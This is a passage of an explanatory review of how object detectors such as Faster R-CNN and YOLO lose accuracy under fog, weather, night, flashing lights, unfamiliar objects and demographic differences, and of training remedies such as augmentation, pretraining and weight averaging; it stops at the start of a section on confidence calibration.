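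Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, measured how simulated fog affects Faster R-CNN. They trained the detector on clear street photographs from Cityscapes and tested it on copies with fog added. Its average precision (AP) was 36.4 on the clear photographs, 30.2 at a visibility of about 600 metres, 25.1 at 300 metres and 18.7 at 150 metres, a loss of almost half.

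The labels in these pictures came from the clear originals, so the misses include distant objects that the fog would hide from people too. The formula also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, report further faults in some earlier artificial fog, including blue or green tints and distant areas left completely clear. The advantage of artificial fog is that the same street appears with and without it, so nothing else can explain the loss in detection.

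### The standard test

Michaelis and colleagues applied the same idea to many kinds of damage. They adapted a test built for image classifiers to object detectors. It uses 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every test picture. The detector must not be trained on any of them, because the test is meant to measure how well it handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

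Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the detector's average score over all the versions. If P(c, s) is the score with corruption c at severity s, then

mPC = (sum of P(c, s) over 15 corruptions and 5 severities) / 75.

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean).

In the table, the score P is AP50 for Pascal VOC and the stricter COCO-style AP for the other two datasets. Each detector name is followed by the network that extracts its features.

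| Detector and test pictures | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101, COCO | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101, COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The same design kept 60 per cent of its score on Pascal VOC and only 33 per cent on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. Robustness measured on everyday photographs may therefore overstate how robust a detector would be in a car.

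A detector with a higher rPC does not always lose fewer points to corruption. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 18.1 points with ResNet-50 and 17.9 with the larger ResNeXt-101. The larger network had a higher rPC mainly because its clean score was higher, which made a similar loss a smaller share of the total. Better feature extraction still made the detector more accurate on corrupted images. More elaborate versions of the later stages, which classify and adjust the boxes, raised the clean score but not rPC.

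The amount of pixel change is a poor predictor of how much detection degrades. Simulated fog and added brightness alter almost every pixel but leave local patterns in place. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels bright or dark, changes few pixels but severely degrades detection. This is consistent with the networks' heavy reliance on fine detail, which the noise disrupts.

### Why equal severity levels are not equal damage

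Becker and colleagues assembled a larger test, COCO-Degradation, from three existing sets of functions that damage images: 19 from robustness tests, 24 from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 that imitate real camera and system faults. They applied each function at five levels to every COCO validation image, ran the detector YOLOv10 on the damaged images, and repeated the experiment with three other detectors.

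They also measured how much each level altered the pictures. One of their measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning no difference. Two of the sets contain a function called "Gaussian blur", with these average values:

| Source of the blur function | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness tests | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
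| Picture-quality research | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

Level 3 in the lower row is about as strong as level 1 in the upper row. Designers of robustness tests choose settings that stress a detector, while picture-quality researchers want steps that people can tell apart. As expected, functions from the robustness tests generally lowered YOLOv10's score more at the same nominal level.

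Even within one set, a higher level does not always alter the picture more. A simulated fault in gamma correction, the step that adjusts mid-tones, alters the picture noticeably at level 1 (0.068) but hardly at all at level 2 (0.005). Elastic warping is milder at level 3 than at level 1. It also moves the objects without moving their labelled boxes, so some of the errors it produces come from misplaced labels rather than from the detector.

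Five of the 24 picture-quality functions produced no measurable pixel error at any level, according to the team's own tables. Including those pictures would raise a detector's average without testing its robustness. An rPC of 60 per cent therefore means little without the list of corruptions and their settings. The safest use of the figure is to compare detectors tested on the same set of damaged pictures.

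The simulated camera and system faults also caused abrupt failures that the older tests represent poorly. An equal average over all corruptions does not reflect how much each one matters in any particular use. For example, frost matters little in a factory with steady lighting, but a loose cable could stop the inspection line.

Another approach is to increase the damage until detection first fails. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) did this in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, using artificial fog, rain, snow and four lighting conditions. On a scale where 100 per cent is the strongest effect their software can produce, Faster R-CNN first failed at 72 per cent on average and the YOLO models at 43 per cent.

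This method comes closer to what an engineer needs to set the limits of an operating domain, but it has two gaps. It compares the detector's result with its own result on the undamaged picture, so a detector that is consistently wrong can score well. The 72 per cent figure also refers to a software setting, so someone would still have to match the scale to visibility in metres in real weather.

### Real rain, snow and darkness

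Michaelis and colleagues checked their artificial corruptions against BDD100K, a collection of driving videos with labels for weather and time of day. A Faster R-CNN trained only on clear-weather pictures kept 99 per cent of its AP in rain and 85 per cent in snow. One trained only on daytime pictures kept 72 per cent at night. Many of the "rainy" pictures show only a wet road, so the rain result may overstate how well the detector works in falling rain.

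Mahin, Das and colleagues found much larger losses in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, then tested them without further training on fog, rain, snow and night pictures from another collection, ACDC. The table gives each detector's clear-weather mAP50 over cars, buses, trucks and people, and the percentage of that score lost in each condition.

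| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.67 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.68 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Night did the most harm to every detector. The study attributes the losses to weather and lighting alone, but much else changed between the two collections. BDD100K shows American roads. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded *ACDC* in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, which they mounted in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. They also kept only the parts of each recording where the bad conditions were intense, which may explain much of the gap between a loss of 1 per cent in BDD100K's rain and 19 to 35 per cent in ACDC's.

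The fog results show that the scenes differed in difficulty for reasons other than weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), and the study's formula records any such gain as a loss of zero. Fog does not make pedestrians easier to see, so the foggy Swiss scenes must have been easier than the clear American ones in some other way. One likely reason is lighter traffic, since the Swiss pictures average 4.4 labelled cars each, compared with 11.1 in the American ones.

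A better comparison was possible. Sakaridis and colleagues had photographed nearly the same views in clear weather, and testing the detectors on those pictures, once the objects in them were labelled, would have separated the effect of weather from that of country and camera. Mahin and colleagues also do not explain why the rain set has 1,661 pictures when the ACDC collection, as first published, had only 1,000 rainy ones.

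Rare vehicles also strongly affect the night figures. Each of the four classes counts equally in the average, but the night pictures contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks, but with so few examples, its true recall for trucks at night could plausibly be between about 10 and 43 per cent. Buses and trucks make up less than 3 per cent of the objects but account for nearly three-quarters of the fall in YOLO11m's average. For cars and people alone, the average falls by 27 per cent instead of 54.

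That lower figure is close to the 28 per cent that Faster R-CNN lost at night within BDD100K, where the day and night pictures came from the same collection. The two experiments used different scores and detectors, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. Still, a quarter to a third is probably a better estimate of the loss for common objects than half, at least for detectors trained only on daytime pictures.

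The loss for pedestrians is still serious. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 0.55 in clear weather to 0.36 at night, which means it missed about 45 of every 100 labelled people in clear weather and 64 at night. Its precision barely changed (0.75 and 0.74), so the boxes it returned were about as likely to be correct as before. A system that looks only at those boxes would therefore get little sign that the detector was missing more people.

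Cars held up well, but trucks and buses did much worse. A plausible explanation is a shortage of examples, since the training pictures contained 139,549 cars but only 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses. This is more plausible than Mahin and colleagues' suggestion that cars held up well because they are large and have a distinctive structure, since buses and trucks are larger still. Swiss buses may also look unlike American ones, which would lower the score for buses in any weather.

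The study calls Faster R-CNN the most robust detector because it kept 80 per cent of its clear-weather score on average, compared with 75 per cent for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m was more accurate in all four conditions, so an engineer choosing between the two for a car would normally prefer it. Its confidence scores also matched its accuracy more closely.

DETR came last, but its score was already poor in clear weather, at 0.28. All five detectors used the same learning rate and number of training rounds, which may have suited DETR badly. The result is weak evidence about transformer-based detectors in general.

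### Smoke, floods and thick fog

Few collections of real bad-weather pictures are large enough to settle how weather affects detection. Foggy Driving, for example, has only 101 images (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026). For *XWOD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,010 real pictures from public sources and dashboard cameras, with 42,924 labelled vehicles and people. The pictures cover seven conditions, including floods, tornadoes and wildfires, but half show floods because people publish many photographs of them.

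Unlike Mahin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained their detectors on bad-weather pictures. The results for the medium-sized YOLO11 were still very uneven.

| Condition | Pictures in the collection | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 665 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Tornado | 1,164 | 57.7 | 75.4 |
| Flooding | 5,151 | 43.7 | 53.2 |
| Haze, sand or dust | 560 | 35.1 | 38.8 |
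| Snow | 1,203 | 32.2 | 69.8 |
| Fog | 306 | 21.9 | 66.1 |
| Wildfire | 961 | 15.4 | 60.6 |

In wildfire scenes the detector found fewer than one object in six. The true share may be even lower, because the annotators left out objects too obscured for a person to recognise with confidence. Precision in fog and wildfire stayed above 60 per cent, so most errors were again misses.

Smoke and fog both reduce contrast, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the poor results. But the table's caption suggests that they may have trained a separate model for each condition. If so, the fog model learned from perhaps 200 pictures, which could also explain its poor results. A shortage of pictures cannot fully explain the results for wildfire, which has more pictures than heavy rain. Objects in the wildfire pictures also fill more of the frame on average than those in any other condition, which should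 make them easier to detect.

The three studies' fog results differ widely, but they are hard to compare because only the computed fog has a known thickness. Faster R-CNN lost half its AP in computed fog, Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost almost nothing in Swiss fog, and YOLO11 found about a fifth of the objects in XWOD's fog. The Swiss and XWOD conditions are described only as "fog", which can mean a visibility of anything from a few metres to a kilometre. The real-weather scores are therefore hard to apply to an operating domain that permits "light fog" unless somebody measures the visibility when taking the pictures.

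XWOD contains no matching clear-weather pictures, so it shows how accurate detectors are in extreme weather but not how much accuracy they lose because of it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the practical need for such evidence with US government figures that link about 12 per cent of road crashes to weather, and with a federal investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

### Do newer and larger models cope better?

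Chen and colleagues trained three generations of YOLO in five sizes each. These are the mAP50 scores, in per cent, for three of the sizes.

| Generation | Smallest | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (2023) | 49.2 | 54.7 | 52.7 |
| YOLO11 (2024) | 46.9 | 53.8 | 52.6 |
| YOLO26 (2026) | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

Medium-sized models scored 5 to 7 points higher than the smallest ones, but accuracy did not rise steadily with further increases in size or with newer generations. On ordinary COCO pictures, accuracy does keep rising with size. The training set had only 6,206 pictures, which may have been too few for the largest models. Chen and colleagues report one score per model, so differences of about a point may also be due to chance.

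A detector's size mattered much more in *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested detectors that search for whatever object a user names in words, using COCO pictures damaged by pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. At an early stage of training, the smallest of the three sizes of GLEE detector kept 54 per cent of its score on pixelated pictures, and the largest kept 88 per cent. The largest version of YOLO-World, a convolutional detector that also searches for named objects, kept 27 per cent.

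How much performance a detector lost depended mainly on the network that extracts features from the image. Detectors with similar feature extractors lost similar amounts, regardless of the rest of their design or training. Michaelis and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with older detectors. Among large transformers, though, increasing the size further helped little, and a network with 195 million parameters did about as well as one with 303 million.

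The two studies can both be right. Chen and colleagues varied the size of broadly similar YOLO models and trained them on images of bad weather. Pathak and colleagues compared very different feature extractors on artificially damaged images, using damage that most of the detectors had not been trained to handle. A carmaker may gain more from a different feature extractor than from the next larger YOLO model, if the car's computer can run the new extractor fast enough.

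How much image degradation hurts detection also depends on what is in the picture. Pathak and colleagues found that pixelation hurt the detection of small objects most. Detectors were very robust when a picture had only one or two objects, but robustness fell as the number rose, levelling off at around ten. Overlap between objects made surprisingly little difference. A crowded street with distant pedestrians is therefore a much harder test than a quiet road with one nearby car, even when both images are degraded in the same way.

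### Flashing emergency lights

Some conditions, such as flashing emergency lights, change several times a second. Feldman, Shams and colleagues studied these lights in *PaniCar* (2025), after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They mounted flashing red and blue lights on a white Honda and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They then ran four publicly available detectors on every frame.

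With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, the SSD detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. At a threshold of 0.5, the car would disappear from the detector's output and return moments later.

The cause is lens flare, light that scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture. To confirm the link, Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at a set of blue lights that flashed about 1.3 times a second. The confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 11 metres between flashes.

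The effect depended on the lights and on the time of day. Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90 per cent of frames with the blue lights, but its confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with the red and blue set. In another test, which used a phone camera five metres from a car with its lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. The lower score would still pass a threshold of 0.5, but only by 0.09.

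Because neighbouring frames contain nearly the same flare, a detector that misses the car in one is likely to miss it in the next. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one condition causes failures across several frames, sensors or models. Feldman and colleagues added three tracking programs, which link detections from frame to frame, and none made up for the lost detections.

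These findings do not establish why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues had access to Tesla's camera but not its detectors, and they note that investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. When they reported their findings to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances.

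## Unfamiliar objects, people and places, and what training can do

A detector can also fail on a sharp, well-lit picture of something that was rare or absent in its training images. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a detector processes in use and those it was trained on. Distribution shift can come from bad weather or from the content of the scene, such as a car lying on its roof, a three-wheeled delivery van, or a street in a country whose buses look different.

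The extreme case is an object from a class that nobody labelled. A detector trained on COCO can output only COCO's 80 classes, which do not include pushchairs. Training treats everything without a label as background, so the network learns to return no box for the pushchairs in its training photographs. In use, the detector will probably miss a pushchair or label it as something similar, such as a bicycle.

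### Cartoons, tattoos and origami

To measure how much detectors depend on the look of their training photographs, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, searched the web for COCO's 80 classes in six unusual settings. They labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 pictures. A Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary COCO photographs had these scores:

| Pictures | AP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 37.4 |
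| Rain, snow and fog | 25.1 |
| Paintings | 23.3 |
| Handmade objects, such as toys and origami | 16.3 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 |
| Sketches | 9.8 |

The average over the six settings is 16.4, a loss of about 56 per cent. Sketches keep an object's outline but have no surface texture or colour, so the low score fits the earlier evidence that networks need fine detail as well as shape. A car will rarely have to recognise objects in tattoos, so these figures do not estimate how often a detector fails on the road.

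### Effective robustness

A more accurate detector usually scores higher on unfamiliar pictures too, which makes it hard to tell whether a new design is more robust or just better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. On unfamiliar pictures, the first model's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and the second's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it has lost 14 percentage points while the first has lost only 5.

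Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that, for models trained in the standard way, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under shift very well. They defined effective robustness as whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test.

A value of zero therefore means a typical loss, which may be large. Mao and colleagues fitted the prediction to 11 older detectors and found it to be 0.45 times the COCO score. For Faster R-CNN, the prediction is 0.45 × 37.4, or 16.8, and the actual score is 16.4, which is 0.4 lower.

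The table adds newer detectors. YOLO-World, YOLOE, OV-DEIM and RT-DETR-World are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user names. Their scores come from *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | COCO AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| YOLO-World, small | 38.2 | 11.9 | −5.3 |
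| YOLOE-11, large | 45.1 | 18.8 | −1.5 |
| OV-DEIM, large | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.7 |
| RT-DETR-World, base | 47.2 | 46.2 | +24.9 |
| Detector built on DINOv3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |

The last three lose almost none of their scores. The DINOv3 network is far too large for most cars, but OV-DEIM runs at 91 frames a second on a T4 card and RT-DETR-World at 41. Accepting class names in words is not enough to prevent the loss, since YOLO-World and YOLOE do that too and still lose more than half their scores.

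There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Mao and colleagues warned that large models may have seen cartoons and sketches during pretraining, in which case COCO-O no longer tests them on anything unfamiliar. The pictures may also be easier, since they average 3.9 labelled objects each, compared with about seven in COCO. When a detector scores higher on sketches and tattoos than on ordinary photographs, simpler scenes are presumably part of the reason. However, Mao and colleagues checked one such difference, the larger share of pictures with a single object, and found that it hardly mattered.

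### Things that rarely appear on the web

Pretraining on web pictures may have solved COCO-O, so a harder test needs things that are rare on the web. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) combines 100 small datasets with 564 classes, including medical scans, aerial photographs and factory defects. GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, scores 49.2 AP on an older collection of 13 datasets. Without further training, it scored 15.7 AP on the new collection and 2.1 AP on the medical datasets within it.

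Some of that loss comes mostly from vocabulary rather than vision. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately included classes named with acronyms or specialist terms, and a detector cannot match a term to an object if the term was absent from its training data.

Aerial photographs of more familiar things are also difficult for detectors. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports that *SAM 3*, a large model from 2025 that finds whatever a user describes, reached an mAP50 of only 16.8 on the aerial collection DIOR, which was still the highest score of the five models compared.

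### What an average hides

It is unsurprising when a detector struggles with tattoos, but poor performance on a rare group within ordinary street scenes is harder to notice because that group has little effect on the average.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs from Europe and the United States. They labelled people by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for the American photographs. They counted only people at least 50 pixels high with little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of adults and 43.89 per cent of children.

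Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children. The combined miss rate is therefore 24.3 per cent, barely above the rate for adults. If the detectors had missed every child, it would have risen only to 26.0 per cent.

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2 per cent of adults and 26.1 per cent of children, while PRNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 44.7 and 61.3 per cent. The gaps are similar in percentage points, but Faster R-CNN was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. The study did not count false alarms, so Faster R-CNN may have missed fewer people partly because it returned more boxes.

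Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because of size, since children and undetected people both tend to have small bounding boxes. This is plausible, but children may also be rare in the training data. Comparing detection rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate the two explanations.

The gap by skin tone was only 0.44 percentage points, with average miss rates of 30.15 per cent for people with light skin and 29.71 per cent for people with dark skin. But three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, although those differences could be due to chance.

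Darkness raised the miss rate for every group:

| Average miss rate (%) | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Light skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

At night, the gap between men and women grew from almost nothing to 3.4 points, and was significant for six of the eight detectors. The gap by skin tone grew to 3.2 points, which was not significant. The gap between adults and children grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the night pictures contain only about 70 children, so this increase could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a large gap between adults and children is much stronger, because the gap appears by day and night and in all eight detectors.

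### Searching for combinations that always fail

Li and colleagues knew which groups to compare, but an engineer may not know in advance that a detector has trouble with, say, pink cars seen from behind. Real photographs may also contain too few of these cars to reveal the problem.

In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) generated the missing pictures. Their software cuts a car out of a real photograph, traces its edges, and uses an image generator to produce a car with the same edges in a chosen colour. A second generator turns the car to a chosen angle. The software then sets the car's size and position, and either places it on a plain background or uses a third generator to paint a scene around it. Changing the generators' random starting point gives 16 versions of the same combination, which allowed the team to distinguish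 consistent errors from those specific to one picture.

These are some of the worst combinations on plain backgrounds, with the share of pictures each detector got wrong and the worst detector's most common wrong answer.

| Error rate (%) | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow sports car from the side, grey background | 31 | 100 (motorcycle) | 0 | 50 |
| Pink Smart car, turned 90° | 100 (train) | 55 | 19 | 38 |
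| Small sports car, turned 50°, grey background | 50 | 4 | 100 (aeroplane) | 0 |
| All combinations | 30 | 17 | 27 | 7 |

Faster R-CNN recognised every one of the generated yellow sports cars that RetinaNet classified as motorcycles, so the images looked enough like cars for at least one detector. This weakens the objection that the generated cars look wrong.

In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the object detector FCOS misclassified a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 versions of the scene with painted backgrounds. When they made the car larger, FCOS classified it correctly in 13 of the 16. FCOS also misclassified a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 versions of another scene, but turning the car by 10 degrees eliminated the error in every version. Changing only the car's colour could change how RetinaNet, another detector, classified it.

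Errors this narrow are easy to miss with ordinary test photographs. They may also be rare on real roads, and the method does not estimate how often drivers would encounter them. It tests one car at a time, so it does not cover cars that partly hide one another.

### Changing the training pictures

A developer who finds such a weakness can add more training pictures of the combination that causes it. Most research has the broader aim of building a detector that copes with changes nobody has listed in advance. The easiest way to attempt this is to vary the pictures already in the training set.

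Stylised training, which uses repainted photographs like those of Geirhos and colleagues, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 in Mao and colleagues' tests, but lowered its score on ordinary COCO by 0.7 points. The gain may be smaller on an unfamiliar street, because repainted photographs look rather like paintings and most of COCO-O consists of art and handicrafts.

MixUp lays two training pictures over each other and keeps the boxes from both. When Mao and colleagues removed it from the training of the small detector YOLOX-S, its COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Removing random colour changes lowered the score by only 0.3 points. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes several related methods. Mosaic puts parts of several pictures into one, which weakens the link between an object and its usual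 background. Other methods alter the average and spread of each feature inside the network, because these carry much of a picture's style and little of its content.

Training on noisy or blurred pictures is another option, but it tends to protect only against similar kinds of damage, so training on blur is poor preparation for a change of colour. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by how much training a classifier on one protected it against the others. In their tests of 21 other classifiers, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different groups.

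### More varied data and larger pretraining

Taori and colleagues found only one remedy, training on larger and more varied data, that helped classifiers with several kinds of natural shift. Even that was unreliable, and some models trained on 100 times as many pictures gained no robustness.

Mao and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN show why effective robustness is useful here. Pretraining the whole detector on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, raised its COCO score by 4.7 points and its COCO-O score by 2.9. The COCO improvement alone would predict a COCO-O gain of 2.1 points, so less than a point was extra robustness. Pretraining only the feature extractor on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised the COCO-O score by only 2.3 points, but about 1.6 of those were extra robustness.

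Pretraining on a much larger scale probably explains most of the recent progress on COCO-O. *DINOv3* trained a feature extractor on images without labels, then froze it and trained only a detector of 100 million parameters on top, using Objects365 and COCO. Because the extractor was frozen, the detection training could not overwrite what it had learned. RT-DETR-World uses a smaller frozen DINOv3 network in the same way.

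A larger network does not help with every task. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) describes detectors built on frozen DINOv3 networks of several sizes. On one dataset of blueberry clusters, all the detectors scored extremely low, and those with larger networks did little better. The berries are small and crowded, the network divides the picture into fairly coarse patches, and the labels may not suit bounding boxes.

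### Adapting to a known place

A hospital or factory usually knows where its detector will work and can collect pictures there. Developers can use these pictures for alignment even if nobody has labelled them. In the classic version, a second network is trained to predict from the features whether a picture came from the original training data or the new site, and the feature extractor is trained to make that impossible. Features that do not reveal where a picture came from should work on both.

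Feature alignment has been less successful for detectors than for classifiers. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work that found only limited gains, apparently because objects fill a small part of most pictures and the method mostly aligned the backgrounds. Later methods also align the features of each candidate object.

Labels help far more, even in small numbers. Robicheaux and colleagues gave GroundingDINO ten labelled examples of each class and trained it further:

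| Datasets | AP before | AP after ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 |

With the full training sets, the smallest version of YOLOv8 reached 54.9, much better than a large detector trained on only ten examples of each class. YOLO11 led YOLOv8 by 1 to 2 points on COCO but by 0.4 at most here, so a manufacturer with its own labelled pictures may gain little from a newer model.

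Adapting a detector by training it further on a narrow set of classes can weaken its detection of everything else. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measured this effect in detectors adapted to two specialised domains. Faster R-CNN's recall for objects outside the new classes, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by 12 points in one domain and 21 in the other. YOLOX lost about as much. Such a loss would matter in a car, though it hardly matters on an inspection line that handles only one product.

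### Averaging the old and new weights

Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, in *WiSE-OD*, a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference WACV, tried to keep the benefits of both the original and the adapted detector. They started with detectors trained on COCO's colour photographs and fine-tuned them on infrared pictures, meaning that they continued the training on the new images. They then averaged the two networks, weight by weight:

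new weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × fine-tuned weights.

When λ is 0.5, the networks have equal weight. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it runs no slower and needs no further training. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 on infrared images of pedestrians, before and after the team added 14 corruptions at the highest severity.

| Faster R-CNN | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
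|---|---|---|
| Original COCO weights | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 93.7 | 56.4 |
| Only the final layers trained | 91.8 | 71.0 |
| Average of original and fully fine-tuned weights | 96.1 | 75.1 |

Averaging scored 18.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the corrupted pictures and slightly higher on clean ones. Training only the final layers, which is simpler, came within about four points of averaging on the corrupted pictures. In the worst case, severely reduced contrast, the fine-tuned detector scored zero and the averaged one only 10.6, compared with 47.5 for the original weights.

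### Do gains on artificial damage carry over?

Medeiros and colleagues also tested their method on real changes of scene. They trained detectors on daytime infrared images from the M3FD dataset and tested them in rain, in fog, at night and indoors. The table shows how many AP50 points were gained by adding averaging to ordinary fine-tuning. The two columns for artificial damage use different infrared datasets.

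| Detector | Artificial, severe | Artificial, mild | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +18.7 | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| FCOS | +15.3 | +6.1 | −1.6 |
| RetinaNet | +12.6 | +2.6 | −1.1 |

On the stricter COCO-style AP, the same three detectors gained 1 to 2 points under real changes, but all three got worse at night. A fourth detector, the small YOLOv8n, gained 6.3 points overall and 7.1 at night. Medeiros and colleagues describe the improvement on real pictures as consistent, but the only gains they cite as evidence are YOLOv8n's.

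These tests used different pictures as well as different kinds of change, so the comparison is not exact, but it agrees with Taori and colleagues, who found that robustness to artificial changes often transferred poorly, or not at all, to natural ones. Laugros and colleagues found that the choice of corruptions matters. Among their tests of six corruptions, those that drew on all six groups predicted robustness to unusual backgrounds and viewpoints better than those that drew on only two (a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.70).

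Some recent evidence is more favourable. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) concludes that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy, because models that did well on them also did well on the real bad-weather pictures in ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for the average over all corruptions and for artificial snow, but only a weak one for artificial fog and brightness. The comparison appears to concern segmentation models, which label every pixel, so it is indirect evidence about detectors.

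Developers usually need to know whether a particular remedy that helps on artificial pictures will also help on real ones, and a correlation between models does not establish this. Better models tend to do well on both kinds of picture, which is enough to produce a correlation even if no particular remedy carries over. Stylised training helped detectors on both artificial corruptions and COCO-O's real pictures. The artificial test alone would have been misleading for weight averaging, which gave FCOS a 15-point gain on that test but slightly lowered its AP50 on real pictures of rain, fog, darkness and indoor scenes, taken together.

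## Confidence scores and warnings that the detector is failing

A detector that loses accuracy in fog or on an unfamiliar street does less harm if something warns the rest of the system in time. A car can then slow down or hand control to its driver, and a hospital can send the scan to a second radiologist. The obvious source of such a warning is the confidence score the detector gives each bounding box.

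### What a confidence score means

Training raises the scores of boxes that match a labelled object and lowers the scores of the others, so boxes with higher scores are usually more likely to be right. However, a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance of being right. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often its boxes are right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes with scores near 0.8 match a real object of the named class.

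Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. The evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct boxes:

ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in the bin / all boxes) × |share correct − average score|.

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on a set of street photographs, and the evaluator uses two bins.

| Scores | Boxes | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
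|---|---|---|---|---|---|
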